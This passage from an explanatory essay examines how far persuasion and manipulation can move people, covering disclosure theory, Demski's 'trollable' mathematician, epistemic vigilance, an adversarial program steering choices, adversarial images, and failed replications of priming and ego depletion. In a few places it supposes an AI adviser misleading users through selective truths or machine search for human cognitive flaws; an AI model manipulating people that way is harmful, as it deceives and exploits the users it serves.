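When listeners always ask that question, withholding evidence can stop working altogether. Suppose every used car has an inspection report that grades it from 1 to 10, with each grade equally common. Sellers can show the report or withhold it, but they cannot forge it. Buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth.

If no seller showed a report, buyers would value every car at the average, 5.5. Sellers with grades of 6 or more would then do better to show theirs. Buyers would realise that the remaining sellers had grades from 1 to 5, and would value their cars at 3. Sellers with grades of 4 or 5 would then show their reports, which would lower the value of a car without a report to 2, and sellers with a grade of 3 would follow. In the end, only a seller with a grade of 1 would have no reason to show his report, and buyers would infer his grade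 from its absence.

Economists call this unravelling. Hagenbach and Saucet credit the result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published it in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, her best policy is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom and John Roberts later called the buyer's stance the sceptical posture.

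Franke and van Rooij point out that this conclusion is very hard to reconcile with everyday life, where people mislead each other with partial truths all the time. They infer that manipulation succeeds only by exploiting a weakness in the target. She may not realise that the speaker has a motive to mislead her, may not think enough steps ahead, or may have a bias, such as reacting differently to the same outcome when it is described as a loss. They use "manipulation" for any purposeful influence, but their claim is most convincing for influence that harms the person influenced. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor steered a judge who had no such weakness, but left her no worse off than if she had heard nothing.

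### When the conditions for disclosure fail

Unravelling requires claims that the listener can verify, a speaker whose aims she knows, and a known stock of evidence. These conditions often fail, with quite different consequences.

If sellers can say anything and buyers cannot check, all the sellers will call their cars excellent. The word then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a careful buyer ignores it. She cannot be talked into a bad car, but a seller whose car is excellent cannot convince her of it either. Franke and van Rooij explain that, in general, when a speaker gives up nothing by making a claim, the claim is informative only if the listener knows that it suits the speaker to tell the truth. Uncheckable claims can therefore do very little to move a listener who reasons this well, whether the speaker is honest or not.

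A listener who doesn't know the speaker's aims has much less protection. In Breakey's example, Bob has no reason to suspect that Anna is leaving out facts about fetal development, so he will not discount what she tells him. His calculations may be perfect and still lead him to the wrong answer. The choice between two equivalent sentences can also matter. Franke and van Rooij note that a speaker who says "I am not the dishonest kind" reminds the listener that a dishonest kind exists, whereas saying "I am the honest kind" may not.

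Knowing that speakers sometimes mislead doesn't fully protect a listener, because the speaker may expect her to know this. Economists model this with levels of reasoning. A listener at the lowest level takes every message literally. A speaker one level up exploits her, a listener one level above him sees through it, and so on. Vincent Crawford showed that even fully sophisticated players can be deceived if they are unsure how sophisticated their opponent is.

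If listeners do not know what evidence a speaker has, silence becomes ambiguous. Suppose half the car sellers never had an inspection, and buyers cannot tell which half. A seller with a bad report can now pass for one who has none. With the grades as before, sellers graded 1 to 4 keep quiet, and buyers value a silent seller's car at about 4.6. The owner of a car worth 1 gets more than four times its value, while a seller with a good car and no report gets less than the car is worth. Buyers still pay the right price on average across all silent sellers, but they misjudge the value of nearly every individual car.

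The same applies to the sleep remedy. Suppose the customer knows that the company publishes only its successes, and thinks it equally likely to have run five trials or ten. When she sees five favourable results, her confidence in the remedy should rise from 20% to about 32%. This is far below 89%, but still more than the full record of ten trials supports. A speaker who has read far more than the listener, as an AI adviser would have, can exploit this without lying, because the listener cannot tell how much the speaker left out.

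### Argument that adds no new facts

So far the listener has learned something about the world each time her belief moved. People also change their minds when somebody points out something they could have worked out themselves. For example, a man asked how likely it is that two people in a room of 23 share a birthday may say one in ten. A friend then points out that 23 people make 253 pairs, any of which might match. If the man works through the calculation, he will find the chance is just over 50%.

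He knew how many days there are in a year and could multiply, so a perfect Bayesian in his place would have had the answer at once. The theory assumes a listener who has already drawn every consequence of what she believes. No real person has done this, so valid arguments can change people's beliefs a great deal without new evidence. Intelligence helps here, because a more intelligent speaker can find implications that everyone else has missed.

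A persuader can sometimes move a listener's belief in either direction just by choosing which implications to point out. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018), Abram Demski considers a mathematician whose degrees of belief a computer could calculate, and who revises them by Bayes' rule whenever she sees a proof. A "troll" shows her only valid proofs. Demski proves that for a wide range of statements she has seen neither proved nor refuted, the troll can push her belief as low or as high as he likes, and back again.

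Suppose the listener gives a statement X a 50% chance of being true. The troll finds another statement, Y, which she also gives 50% and thinks is unrelated to X. She therefore gives 25% to each of the four combinations of true and false. He then proves to her that X implies Y, which rules out the case where X is true and Y is false. X is true in only 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points, so its probability falls to one-third and her odds on it halve. If he does this ten times with new statements, her belief in X falls below 0.1%. He can raise her belief in X instead by proving that other statements imply it.

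Something like this may happen to real mathematicians. The axiom of choice, a basic assumption about infinite sets, implies that one could in principle cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them as two balls, each the size of the original. Demski suggests that people who learn of this surprising consequence may trust the axiom less, which seems reasonable.

The troll's proofs need not have any bearing on X. In Demski's construction Y is a theorem, so "X implies Y" is true whether or not X is. If the troll had proved Y in the example above, the mathematician would also have eliminated the case in which both statements are false, and X would have stayed at 50%. He misleads her by telling her the less informative of two truths, much as the company did with its leaflet. He can always find another theorem to use, because no computer program can correctly sort all provable statements from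 all refutable ones, so she must always be underrating some theorem.

One of Demski's colleagues thought that the mathematician's mistake was to ignore who was choosing the proofs. She is like someone who guesses the colours in a ball pit from the balls a stranger chooses to show her. Sam Eisenstat found a fix along these lines, which Demski wrote up in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Eisenstat's mathematician treats the sequence of proofs as the output of a random process, and at each step she updates on the fact that this statement came next. Any undecided statement might be the next to appear, so the probability she gives it can never fall below the chance that it appears next. A similar bound stops that probability from rising too close to certainty. In the long run, her beliefs also converge to the same values whatever order the proofs come in.

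This protection is weak. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a later presentation of the result, objected that the probabilities of all possible next statements can't add up to more than 1, so at most a hundred statements can have a floor of 1% or higher. A troll can still push belief in all the others almost to zero. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, another of Demski's posts, suggests that trolling the original kind of mathematician is fairly easy, because a troll with limited computing power can succeed with proofs that shift her odds less at each step.

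The limit on rational persuasion still holds, but in a weaker form. A sound argument cannot prove a falsehood. But while a question is open, a listener's confidence in the answer depends partly on which implications she has been shown, so a speaker who knows more of them can influence her by choosing which to show her, without saying anything false. It is unclear how much this matters for human listeners. Demski's mathematician revises her beliefs after every proof, whereas people often ignore an implication when they don't see why it matters, which probably makes them harder to influence but also slower to learn.

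## Whether manipulation has a limit in principle

Bayes' rule limits honest persuasion because it fixes how far each piece of evidence should move a listener. Manipulation works on people who break the rule, and no theorem limits how badly a person can break it. Suppose the mother who is still driving mistakes each repetition of her son's warning for fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten repetitions will raise her confidence in the warning from 20% to more than 99%. If she makes this mistake only for the first three, ten repetitions will raise it to 67%. Her eyesight is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it how far he can push her.

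Whether manipulation has a limit therefore depends on which flaws people have, how widely they share them and how easily someone else can find them. Manipulation may be limited because evolution has left few serious flaws, or because the remaining ones differ so much from person to person that a manipulator has to start afresh with every listener. But a computer can search for flaws far faster than people can, and it might find some that no human has found.

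### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. They reason that a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker does best to say whatever will have the effect he wants, true or false. If listening did people more harm than good on average, they would do better to stop. Since people talk all the time, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners judge whom to believe well enough to benefit on average, and that this ability evolved together with communication.

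Part of this vigilance concerns the speaker, who must be both competent and benevolent to be worth believing. Children start to assess this early. Two-year-olds often contradict statements they believe to be false, three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. Listeners also assess the message, so they may accept an argument from a speaker they distrust because they can see that the conclusion follows.

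Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert in the early 1990s seemed to show that people automatically believe what they are told and reject it only afterwards. Volunteers read supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Volunteers who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the volunteers had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov did not find automatic belief when they used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". People apparently check what seems important to them, so a speaker may be able to manipulate them by making an important claim look trivial.

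Vigilance has other weak points. People are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. They also judge a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing his face for a tenth of a second, and these judgements correlate at 0.73 with the ones people make without a time limit. A speaker who can choose how he looks and sounds could exploit both weaknesses.

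Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), uses this account to explain why mass persuasion is difficult. The University of New England's notice of his talk *Not Born Yesterday* gives Nazi propaganda and American presidential campaigns as examples of failed mass persuasion. When people accept false confessions or quack medicine, Mercier blames bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. He may be right about ordinary life, but the limit on manipulation depends on how bad the bugs are. People could resist almost every attempt to manipulate them and still have a flaw that the right message would exploit. A *Book Review* on the site Traditions of Conflict agrees that people are discriminating but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

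Some people extend the evolutionary argument to say that if humans have tried to deceive each other for as long as they have been able to talk, selection has had time to refine both persuasion and resistance, so a defence against any easy exploit should have evolved by now. This is a good reason to doubt that some simple phrase makes everyone obey, but a much weaker reason to doubt that influences our ancestors never met could work. Selection also shaped appetite, and food companies still found products that people overeat. Vigilance can also benefit people on average while leaving them open to a serious loss. For example, a listener who gains 1 from each of 99 honest messages and loses 50 on the hundredth is still better off listening.

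A manipulator also has trouble learning what works. Suppose one opening line succeeds with 22% of listeners and another with 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, he would have to try each line on about 6,500 people. No human persuader keeps records on that scale, but a machine that talked to millions of people could keep them, at least for outcomes it could observe, such as a purchase.

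### A program trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program, the adversary, that finds and exploits regularities in how people choose. Training it on live volunteers would have taken too long, so they first fitted a neural network to records of people playing a simple game, so that it could predict a player's next move. The adversary then played against this model many thousands of times and learned by trial and error how to steer its moves.

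In the main game, a volunteer chose repeatedly between a left and a right square, and a smiling or sad face showed whether he had won a cent. The adversary decided where the rewards were before each choice, but had to place exactly 25 on each side. In a test on 157 new volunteers, players chose the adversary's target side 70% of the time, compared with 50% if equal rewards had led to equal choices. The adversary's main tactic was to put rewards on the target side when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other side's rewards when he was unlikely to see them. As with the sleep-remedy company's leaflet, the player drew a fairly sensible conclusion from an unrepresentative sample. The result is therefore partly a case of selected evidence, and a careful reasoner who did not suspect the selection might have done little better.

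The adversary had a smaller effect on a test of attention. Over 350 trials, people had to press a key for a common shape and not press it for a rare one. People made 11.7 mistakes on average when the adversary chose the order of the shapes, against 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game had ten rounds. In each, a volunteer received 20 units of money and could give any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner that repaid at random. A version trained for fairness narrowed the gap between the players' earnings.

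This setup is not much like conversation. The adversary controlled everything the player learned, the stakes were tiny, and players had no settled preference between the two squares beforehand. A large shift in choices between two equivalent options is weak evidence about whether anyone could reverse a conviction.

The exploits also worked much less well on a kind of learner they weren't trained on. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on human data got the model of human players to choose the target option 76% of the time. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm got the same model to choose it only 58% of the time, which is less than a third of the first adversary's gain over 50%. Two people are presumably more alike than a person and that algorithm, but a manipulator with a poor model of his listener should still expect some loss of this kind.

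Human designers did about as well as the trained adversary. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry in an open competition on the same task. The competition tested all its entries on 3,521 people. The winners' handmade algorithm led players to choose the target side 69.8% of the time, a standardised effect of 1.16, though some players hardly responded to it. It gave rewards on the target side at regular, slowly lengthening intervals and broke the pattern whenever the player tried the other side. *Behind RaCaS*, the winners' own account, says the idea came from watching colleagues who kept announcing that they had worked out the logic. Technion UK (2025) credits the most effective schedule to a computational model called CATIE, but it is probably referring to schedules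 fixed in advance. The winners also entered schedules of that kind, and the best reached about 64%.

Such large effects may not occur outside a game the experimenter controls. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) in which the average effect was only 0.04 after correcting for unpublished results.

### Images altered to mislead people

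Researchers have searched much harder for flaws in vision. Slightly altered photographs, called adversarial examples, can make image-recognition software label a school bus an ostrich while people still see a bus. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether alterations that fool many programs also affect people. They showed 38 volunteers altered photographs for about 63 milliseconds each. When neither permitted answer was right, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane, volunteers were more likely than chance to choose the answer that the alteration favoured. The alterations also caused extra errors when the right answer was available, but they generally did not fool people with unlimited time to look.

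Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report a standardised effect of 0.66 for what appears to be the same experiment. They then removed the time limit and made the changes much fainter. For example, people saw two altered versions of a photograph of a vase and had to choose the more cat-like one. The pictures stayed in full view, so this is separate from the disputed research on subliminal messages. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that volunteers typically felt their choice was arbitrary. Yet when no colour value changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, they chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials, a standardised effect of about 0.2. A neural network that had played no part in making the pictures chose it on 85% of trials.

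Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found far larger effects on human vision by designing their alterations with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. These networks match the responses of the primate visual system more closely than ordinary networks do. Volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the strongest alterations designed to disrupt recognition, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the researchers designed the alterations to make volunteers see a particular animal, 60% of answers named it, against 11% by chance.

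These alterations were larger than the ones Veerabadran and colleagues used, but still much smaller than the typical difference between two natural photographs. Their size alone does not explain the result, because equally large alterations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. It is less clear that the viewers made a mistake, since an altered picture of a dog may have become a picture of a cat if most people see a cat in it.

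Even networks that resist adversarial images do not reliably predict how people see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes 1,008 pictures designed to make two such networks confidently disagree. People classified the pictures consistently, but individual networks mostly agreed with them only at chance level. The choice of answers offered can also exaggerate agreement between people and machines. One network labelled a fluorescent orange curve a volcano. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement on such pictures fell to near chance when the other possible answers were similarly plausible, such as a lighter or a table lamp.

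### How much a longer search gains

Suppose, for illustration, that tactics move listeners by 2 percentage points on average, and that their effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 100 tactics will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, an effect of 7 points. The best of a million will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, an effect of nearly 12 points. Searching through ten thousand times as many tactics therefore roughly doubles the gain over an average tactic, from 5 points to just under 10.

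The manipulator must also recognise the best tactic when he tries it. If listeners' changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial on 100 people has a standard error of 2 points, as large as the real differences between tactics. As with replies tested on a simulated listener, about half of the top scorer's apparent lead will be luck. If he tests a million tactics this way, the top scorer's true gain will average about 7 points. Finding it would take 100 million conversations, though he could avoid many of them by dropping weak tactics early.

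Both results depend on the normal curve's thin tails, which make extreme values very rare. Veerabadran and colleagues checked whether a few unusual pictures explained their effect, and in almost every condition they found no evidence against a normal curve. But a sample of pictures can't rule out extreme values that occur once in a million.

Suppose instead that one tactic in 100,000 moves listeners by 40 points. Someone who tries 100 tactics has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while someone who tries a million will almost certainly find one. Measurement error would not hide the effect, which is twenty times the standard error. If the tactic were a simple phrase or gesture, people would probably have discovered it long ago, because so many have tried to persuade each other. They could easily have missed one that required thousands of precise choices.

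Random changes to a picture as large as the ones Gaziv and colleagues used barely affect what people see, so a researcher who tested only random changes would have greatly underestimated how far what people see can be manipulated. Gaziv's team found the effective changes by using a network to work out how to adjust each of the 150,528 numbers that made up a picture. To do the same with words, a manipulator would need a comparably accurate model of how his listener changes her mind. One model of vision worked for a whole pool of viewers because people recognise dogs and cats in much the same way, but they probably differ more in what would make them give up a belief.

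## Subliminal messages, priming and mental fatigue after the failed replications

Advertisers and psychologists claimed to have found flaws in human judgement long before anyone trained a computer to look for them. Supposedly, an advertiser could sell drinks with a slogan shown too briefly to see, and a psychologist could slow a student's walk with a few words about old age, or weaken her willpower by making her resist a plate of biscuits. Such manipulation would be easy, since it would work on ordinary people within minutes and give them no argument to examine. Other researchers have since repeated many of the experiments with far more people, and most of the effects have shrunk almost to nothing.

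### Messages too brief to see

In September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, called a press conference about an experiment at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. He said he had spent six weeks flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds while audiences watched the film *Picnic* (Scientific American, *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*). He claimed that popcorn sales rose by 57.5% and Coke sales by 18.1% (Appel, *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*). Vicary admitted in a 1962 interview that his data were "too small to be meaningful" (quoted in Ornes, 2008, *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*). Nobody has reproduced his result, and psychologists now generally call it a hoax.

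*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined 23 tests of whether hidden messages affect what people choose. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. The average correlation between exposure and choice was 0.06, equivalent to a d of about 0.12. If half of all participants chose the advertised brand, this would mean that roughly 53% of those exposed to the message chose it, compared with 47% of the others. A six-point difference would be valuable to an advertiser. But only three of the 23 tests gave a statistically significant result in favour of subliminal advertising, and all 23 came from journal articles, at a time when journals seldom published studies that found no effect.

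Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, revived the idea in a more modest form. They flashed the brand name Lipton Ice while volunteers did an unrelated visual task, such as spotting an odd letter in a row of capital Bs, and then asked them to choose a drink. The hidden name made thirsty volunteers more likely to choose Lipton Ice but had no effect on the rest. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, had already found that hidden words about thirst made a matching advertisement more persuasive, but again only to thirsty people. Bermeitinger and colleagues later reported the same pattern for tired people and a product meant to help concentration. On this evidence, a hidden message may steer someone who already has a desire but cannot create one.

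A subliminal message doesn't seem to influence people for long. Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found that a hidden brand name influenced what thirsty people chose in a simulated shop, but the effect disappeared when they added a 15-minute wait between the message and the choice. A message flashed during *Picnic*, which runs for nearly two hours, might therefore wear off before the film ended. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* reports that an unseen logo still affected how people classified the brand's name after more than five seconds, which is considered long-term in this field.

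Even the immediate effect on thirsty people is in doubt. In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Huestegge tested 230 people with the name of a well-known drink and found hints of an effect. A second experiment made another 146 people as thirsty as possible, the condition in which the priming should have worked best, and found no effect. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, by contrast, reports an effect in an online experiment on 140 people. Those shown the hidden brand name rated their desire for the drink at 3.4 on average, against 2.6 for those shown a scrambled version. However, the researchers could not control exactly how long the name stayed on each person's screen, and they had to exclude a few people who had consciously seen it.

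*In Visceral Control* (2025) reports that a cue as remote as the colour orange can influence hungry people's food choices. According to the British Psychological Society, an experiment by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues found that warning people about subliminal advertising was enough to protect them from it. However, the warning was so obviously connected to the choice that it might work less well in a supermarket.

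Fear of subliminal messages has outlasted the evidence that they work. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The same clause also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that part of the ban is likely to matter more in practice.

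### Old age and slow walking

*Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996) claimed that reading words associated with old age could affect how people walk. Students at New York University unscrambled jumbled sentences, which for half of them contained such words, and were then secretly timed as they walked down a corridor. The students could see the words, but presumably had no idea that anyone expected them to affect how they walked. Psychologists call this kind of effect behavioural priming, in which a word or picture brings an idea to mind and the idea then influences what the person does.

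Students who had read the old-age words walked more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), an article on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, reports effect sizes of d = 1.04 in the first experiment and 0.79 in a repeat, each with only 30 students. If 1.04 were right and walking speeds followed a bell curve, the average primed student would walk more slowly than 85% of unprimed students. Researchers later reported that reminders of money made people less helpful and reminders of God made them more generous.

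In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment in Belgium with a larger sample. Science News' *The Hot and Cold of Priming* notes that they timed people with infrared sensors, whereas Bargh's team had used a stopwatch. The old-age words made no difference to walking speed. In a second experiment they misled the experimenters, telling half of them that the primed volunteers would walk slowly and the other half that they would walk fast. Primed volunteers slowed down only when the experimenter expected it. The experimenters' manner had probably influenced the volunteers without their noticing, so the experiment does show a kind of hidden influence, but it depended on the experimenter as well as the words.

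Bargh replied that his own experimenters had not known which students had read which words. He also argued that Doyen's team had used so many old-age words that people might have noticed the theme, and that Belgians might not associate age with slowness. Both are possible, but nearly all the Belgian volunteers denied seeing any link between the sentences and their walking, and Doyen's team had chosen the words after surveying 80 people about what they associated with old age. According to Replication Index, the team later ran another version designed to meet Bargh's objections, which also failed to replicate the effect.

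The effect had failed to replicate before Doyen's study. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues ran two experiments in which old-age words slowed people only slightly (d = 0.25 and 0.29), and neither result was significant. Their paper concentrated instead on the finding that people who read the words and then judged Princess Juliana, the elderly Dutch Queen Mother, walked faster than everyone else. A failure to reproduce the original effect was therefore published as a discovery about when the effect reverses. Other replications succeeded, including one in 2011 with a d of 0.70.

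Replication Index combined the 15 tests available by 2012, corrected for missing failures, and estimated an average effect of d = 0.42. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.01 to 0.71. After sixteen years of research, the true average could still have been zero or quite large.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged its leading researchers to settle the matter with joint replications, but they never ran one. If the true effect size (d) was 0.40, a single experiment with 400 people would have had about a 98% chance of detecting it.

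### How small studies produce large effects

An experiment on two groups of 15 people reaches statistical significance at the usual 5% level only if the observed d is at least about 0.75. If journals accept only significant results, every published experiment of this size will report a large effect, even if the true effect is small or zero.

If a prime does nothing and a thousand laboratories each test it on 30 people, about 25 of them will find a significant effect in the predicted direction by luck, and the average d among those 25 will be about 0.9. If journals publish only those 25 results, a reader will see 25 successes out of 25 and a very large effect. This publication bias requires no dishonesty, since each of the 25 teams accurately reported what it observed.

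Some failed replications are known to have gone unpublished. In one line of research, thinking about professors supposedly improved people's scores on a general-knowledge quiz. *Priming Intelligent Behavior* mentions a failed replication from 2001 that did not become public until 2012, and notes that the published effects, with a d of about 1, were larger than many standard effects in cognitive psychology. The psychologist Matthew Lieberman wrote in a 2012 blog post that his own laboratory had failed to reproduce the slow-walking effect and had not published the result.

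Researchers can also raise their chance of a significant result after they have collected data. Someone who measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever is significant has a 23% chance of finding at least one by luck, rather than 5%. Excluding participants whose data don't fit can have a similar effect, as can adding participants until the result becomes significant. A study by Joseph Simmons and colleagues, whose figures Science News reproduces, showed how quickly such choices increase false findings. *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects* (Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks, 2016) found signs of selection or flexible analysis in the research on reminders of money.

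The problem is the same as with the sleep-remedy company that showed customers only its five favourable trials, except that here the researchers may have misled themselves as well as their readers. The usual solution is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a sample size, an outcome and an analysis before collecting data. This makes it much harder to pick the favourable result afterwards.

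### What remains after correction

Defenders of priming pointed out that slow walking was one finding among hundreds. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues averaged 352 effects of words connected with an action or goal, such as *run*, and found an effect size (d) of 0.35, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.41. In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues averaged results from 351 studies of all kinds of primes and found a d of 0.37, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.40. Because missing results can bias such an average, they also recalculated it under different assumptions about which results were missing.

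| Results included, or assumption about missing ones | Average d |
|---|---|
| All results, without correction | 0.37 |
| Unpublished results only | 0.26 |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Successes 100 times as likely to be published as other results | 0.15 |
| Severe selection for significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
| Preregistered experiments only | 0.02 |

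The estimate of 0.27, which preserves a fair amount of the effect, assumes that journals would have published a significant result in the wrong direction as readily as one in the predicted direction. The estimate of 0.03, which leaves almost nothing, assumes that they wanted only the predicted result. The second assumption seems closer to how the field worked, although the finding that people walked faster after thinking about Princess Juliana shows that a reversal could sometimes be published as a discovery. Both estimates also assume very strong selection, and nobody knows how strong it was.

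Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is real. They give little weight to the preregistered experiments, because these supplied only 13 effects, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.24. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Only three of the 224 reports in the meta-analysis were described as preregistered, so the average comes almost entirely from the kind of research that publication bias distorts. The average also combines primes involving flags, money, religion and much else, so it does not identify any single experiment that works reliably. About 84% of the effects came from primes that people could see, so the average is weak evidence about influence outside awareness.

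Better statistics are unlikely to end this argument. Van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, applied two respectable corrections for publication bias to the research on reminders of God. One suggested that the bias explained the whole effect, and the other that the effect was real.

New experiments are more informative. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat 49 published priming experiments as exactly as possible. The replications tested about 30,000 people, ten times as many as the originals. When the team included one of the original researchers, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, with an average d of 0.40. When it did not, none of 52 succeeded, and the average d was 0.002, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03. If none of these primes had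 any effect, 52 attempts would produce about one success by chance on average, and no successes about a quarter of the time.

The independent results were no more scattered than chance alone would make them. If primes worked in some settings and not in others, the results should have varied more. This counts against the common defence that priming depends on context, and that a replication in another country or decade may miss the conditions that made the original work. Mac Giolla and colleagues also reject the suggestion that the replicators lacked skill, since more than 160 researchers took part. Dai and colleagues reply that replicators make choices too, and that journals may now prefer to publish failures. That is a fair warning about any one replication, but it is hard to see how it could explain all 52.

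Researchers still dispute one practical use of priming, showing employees words or pictures about achievement to make them work harder. Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023) defend a moderate effect in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, while *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* attributes much of the apparent success to selective publication and low statistical power.

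Ordinary semantic priming has survived. A person who has just read *nurse* recognises *doctor* faster than someone who has just read *cat*. An earlier meta-analysis that Dai and colleagues summarise estimated the effect of unseen words on the processing of related words at d = 0.80 (interval 0.60 to 1.00), and found no clear sign that small studies had inflated the estimate. Researchers still argue about whether the words are truly unseen, and *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* (2025) examines how reliably these experiments measure visibility.

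A word can bring a related word to mind without anyone noticing, but it was probably a mistake to assume that behaviour would follow just as easily. Recognising *doctor* a fraction of a second sooner doesn't interfere with anything else a person wants to do, whereas an action has to compete with her habits and other desires. Visible cues about something people were about to do anyway seem to work better. *A systematic review and meta analysis of visual cues and primes* (2025) concludes that such cues change how people eat and drink, though different cues suit different people and foods.

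### Self-control as a supply that runs out

The son who nags his mother every night at ten is counting on her being tired. This might work if, as Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998, every act of self-control draws on one limited supply, so that someone who has just used a lot of it has less for the next demand. They called this state ego depletion.

In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in front of freshly baked chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. Students who were allowed only the radishes later gave up on an insoluble puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten the biscuits kept trying for about 19. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the design that became standard. One group of volunteers first does a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word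 that spells a different colour, while another group does a task that does not. Everyone then does a second demanding task, and the researchers compare the two groups.

By 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues had enough experiments for a meta-analysis. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that it covered 198 tests from 83 studies, and *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* gives the average d as 0.62, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.67. The interval is narrow only because there were so many results, and averaging many inflated results gives a precise estimate of an inflated effect. When Evan Carter and Michael McCullough reanalysed the same data and allowed for publication bias, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

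Hagger then helped organise the test that did most to undermine his own earlier figure. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports the same experiment run on 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. The average d was 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. *Developing an open science ‘mindset’*, a first-person account of the project, says the organisers sought support for the procedure from Baumeister and his colleagues before starting.

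Dang (2016) objected in a commentary that the replication's first task was too weak. In Baumeister's version, volunteers crossed out every letter *e* on a page until this became a habit, and then had to resist the habit when the rules changed. The replication left out the first stage, so volunteers had no habit to resist. Dang and colleagues later tried a different task, naming ink colours, in 12 laboratories. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) reports a d of 0.10 among their 1,775 volunteers, which was statistically significant, and 0.16 after they removed people who might have been answering at random.

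Kathleen Vohs, a long-standing collaborator of Baumeister's, led a larger test on 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, published in 2021. The planned analysis gave a d of 0.06, which was not significant, and an analysis that kept every volunteer gave 0.08. Englert and Bertrams deny that this test counts for or against ego depletion. But if the theory's defenders object that short laboratory tasks are too weak to deplete self-control, they need another explanation for why similar tasks seemed to do so in nearly two hundred earlier tests.

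Publication bias and flexible analysis are the most likely explanation. *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset* notes that an experiment needs more than 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.10. If the true effect is that small, an experiment on sixty people will almost always miss it, and any significant estimate it produces will be several times too large. The same article cites a survey in which many ego-depletion researchers admitted to questionable practices, especially reporting only some of the outcomes they had measured.

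### How much the failures rule out

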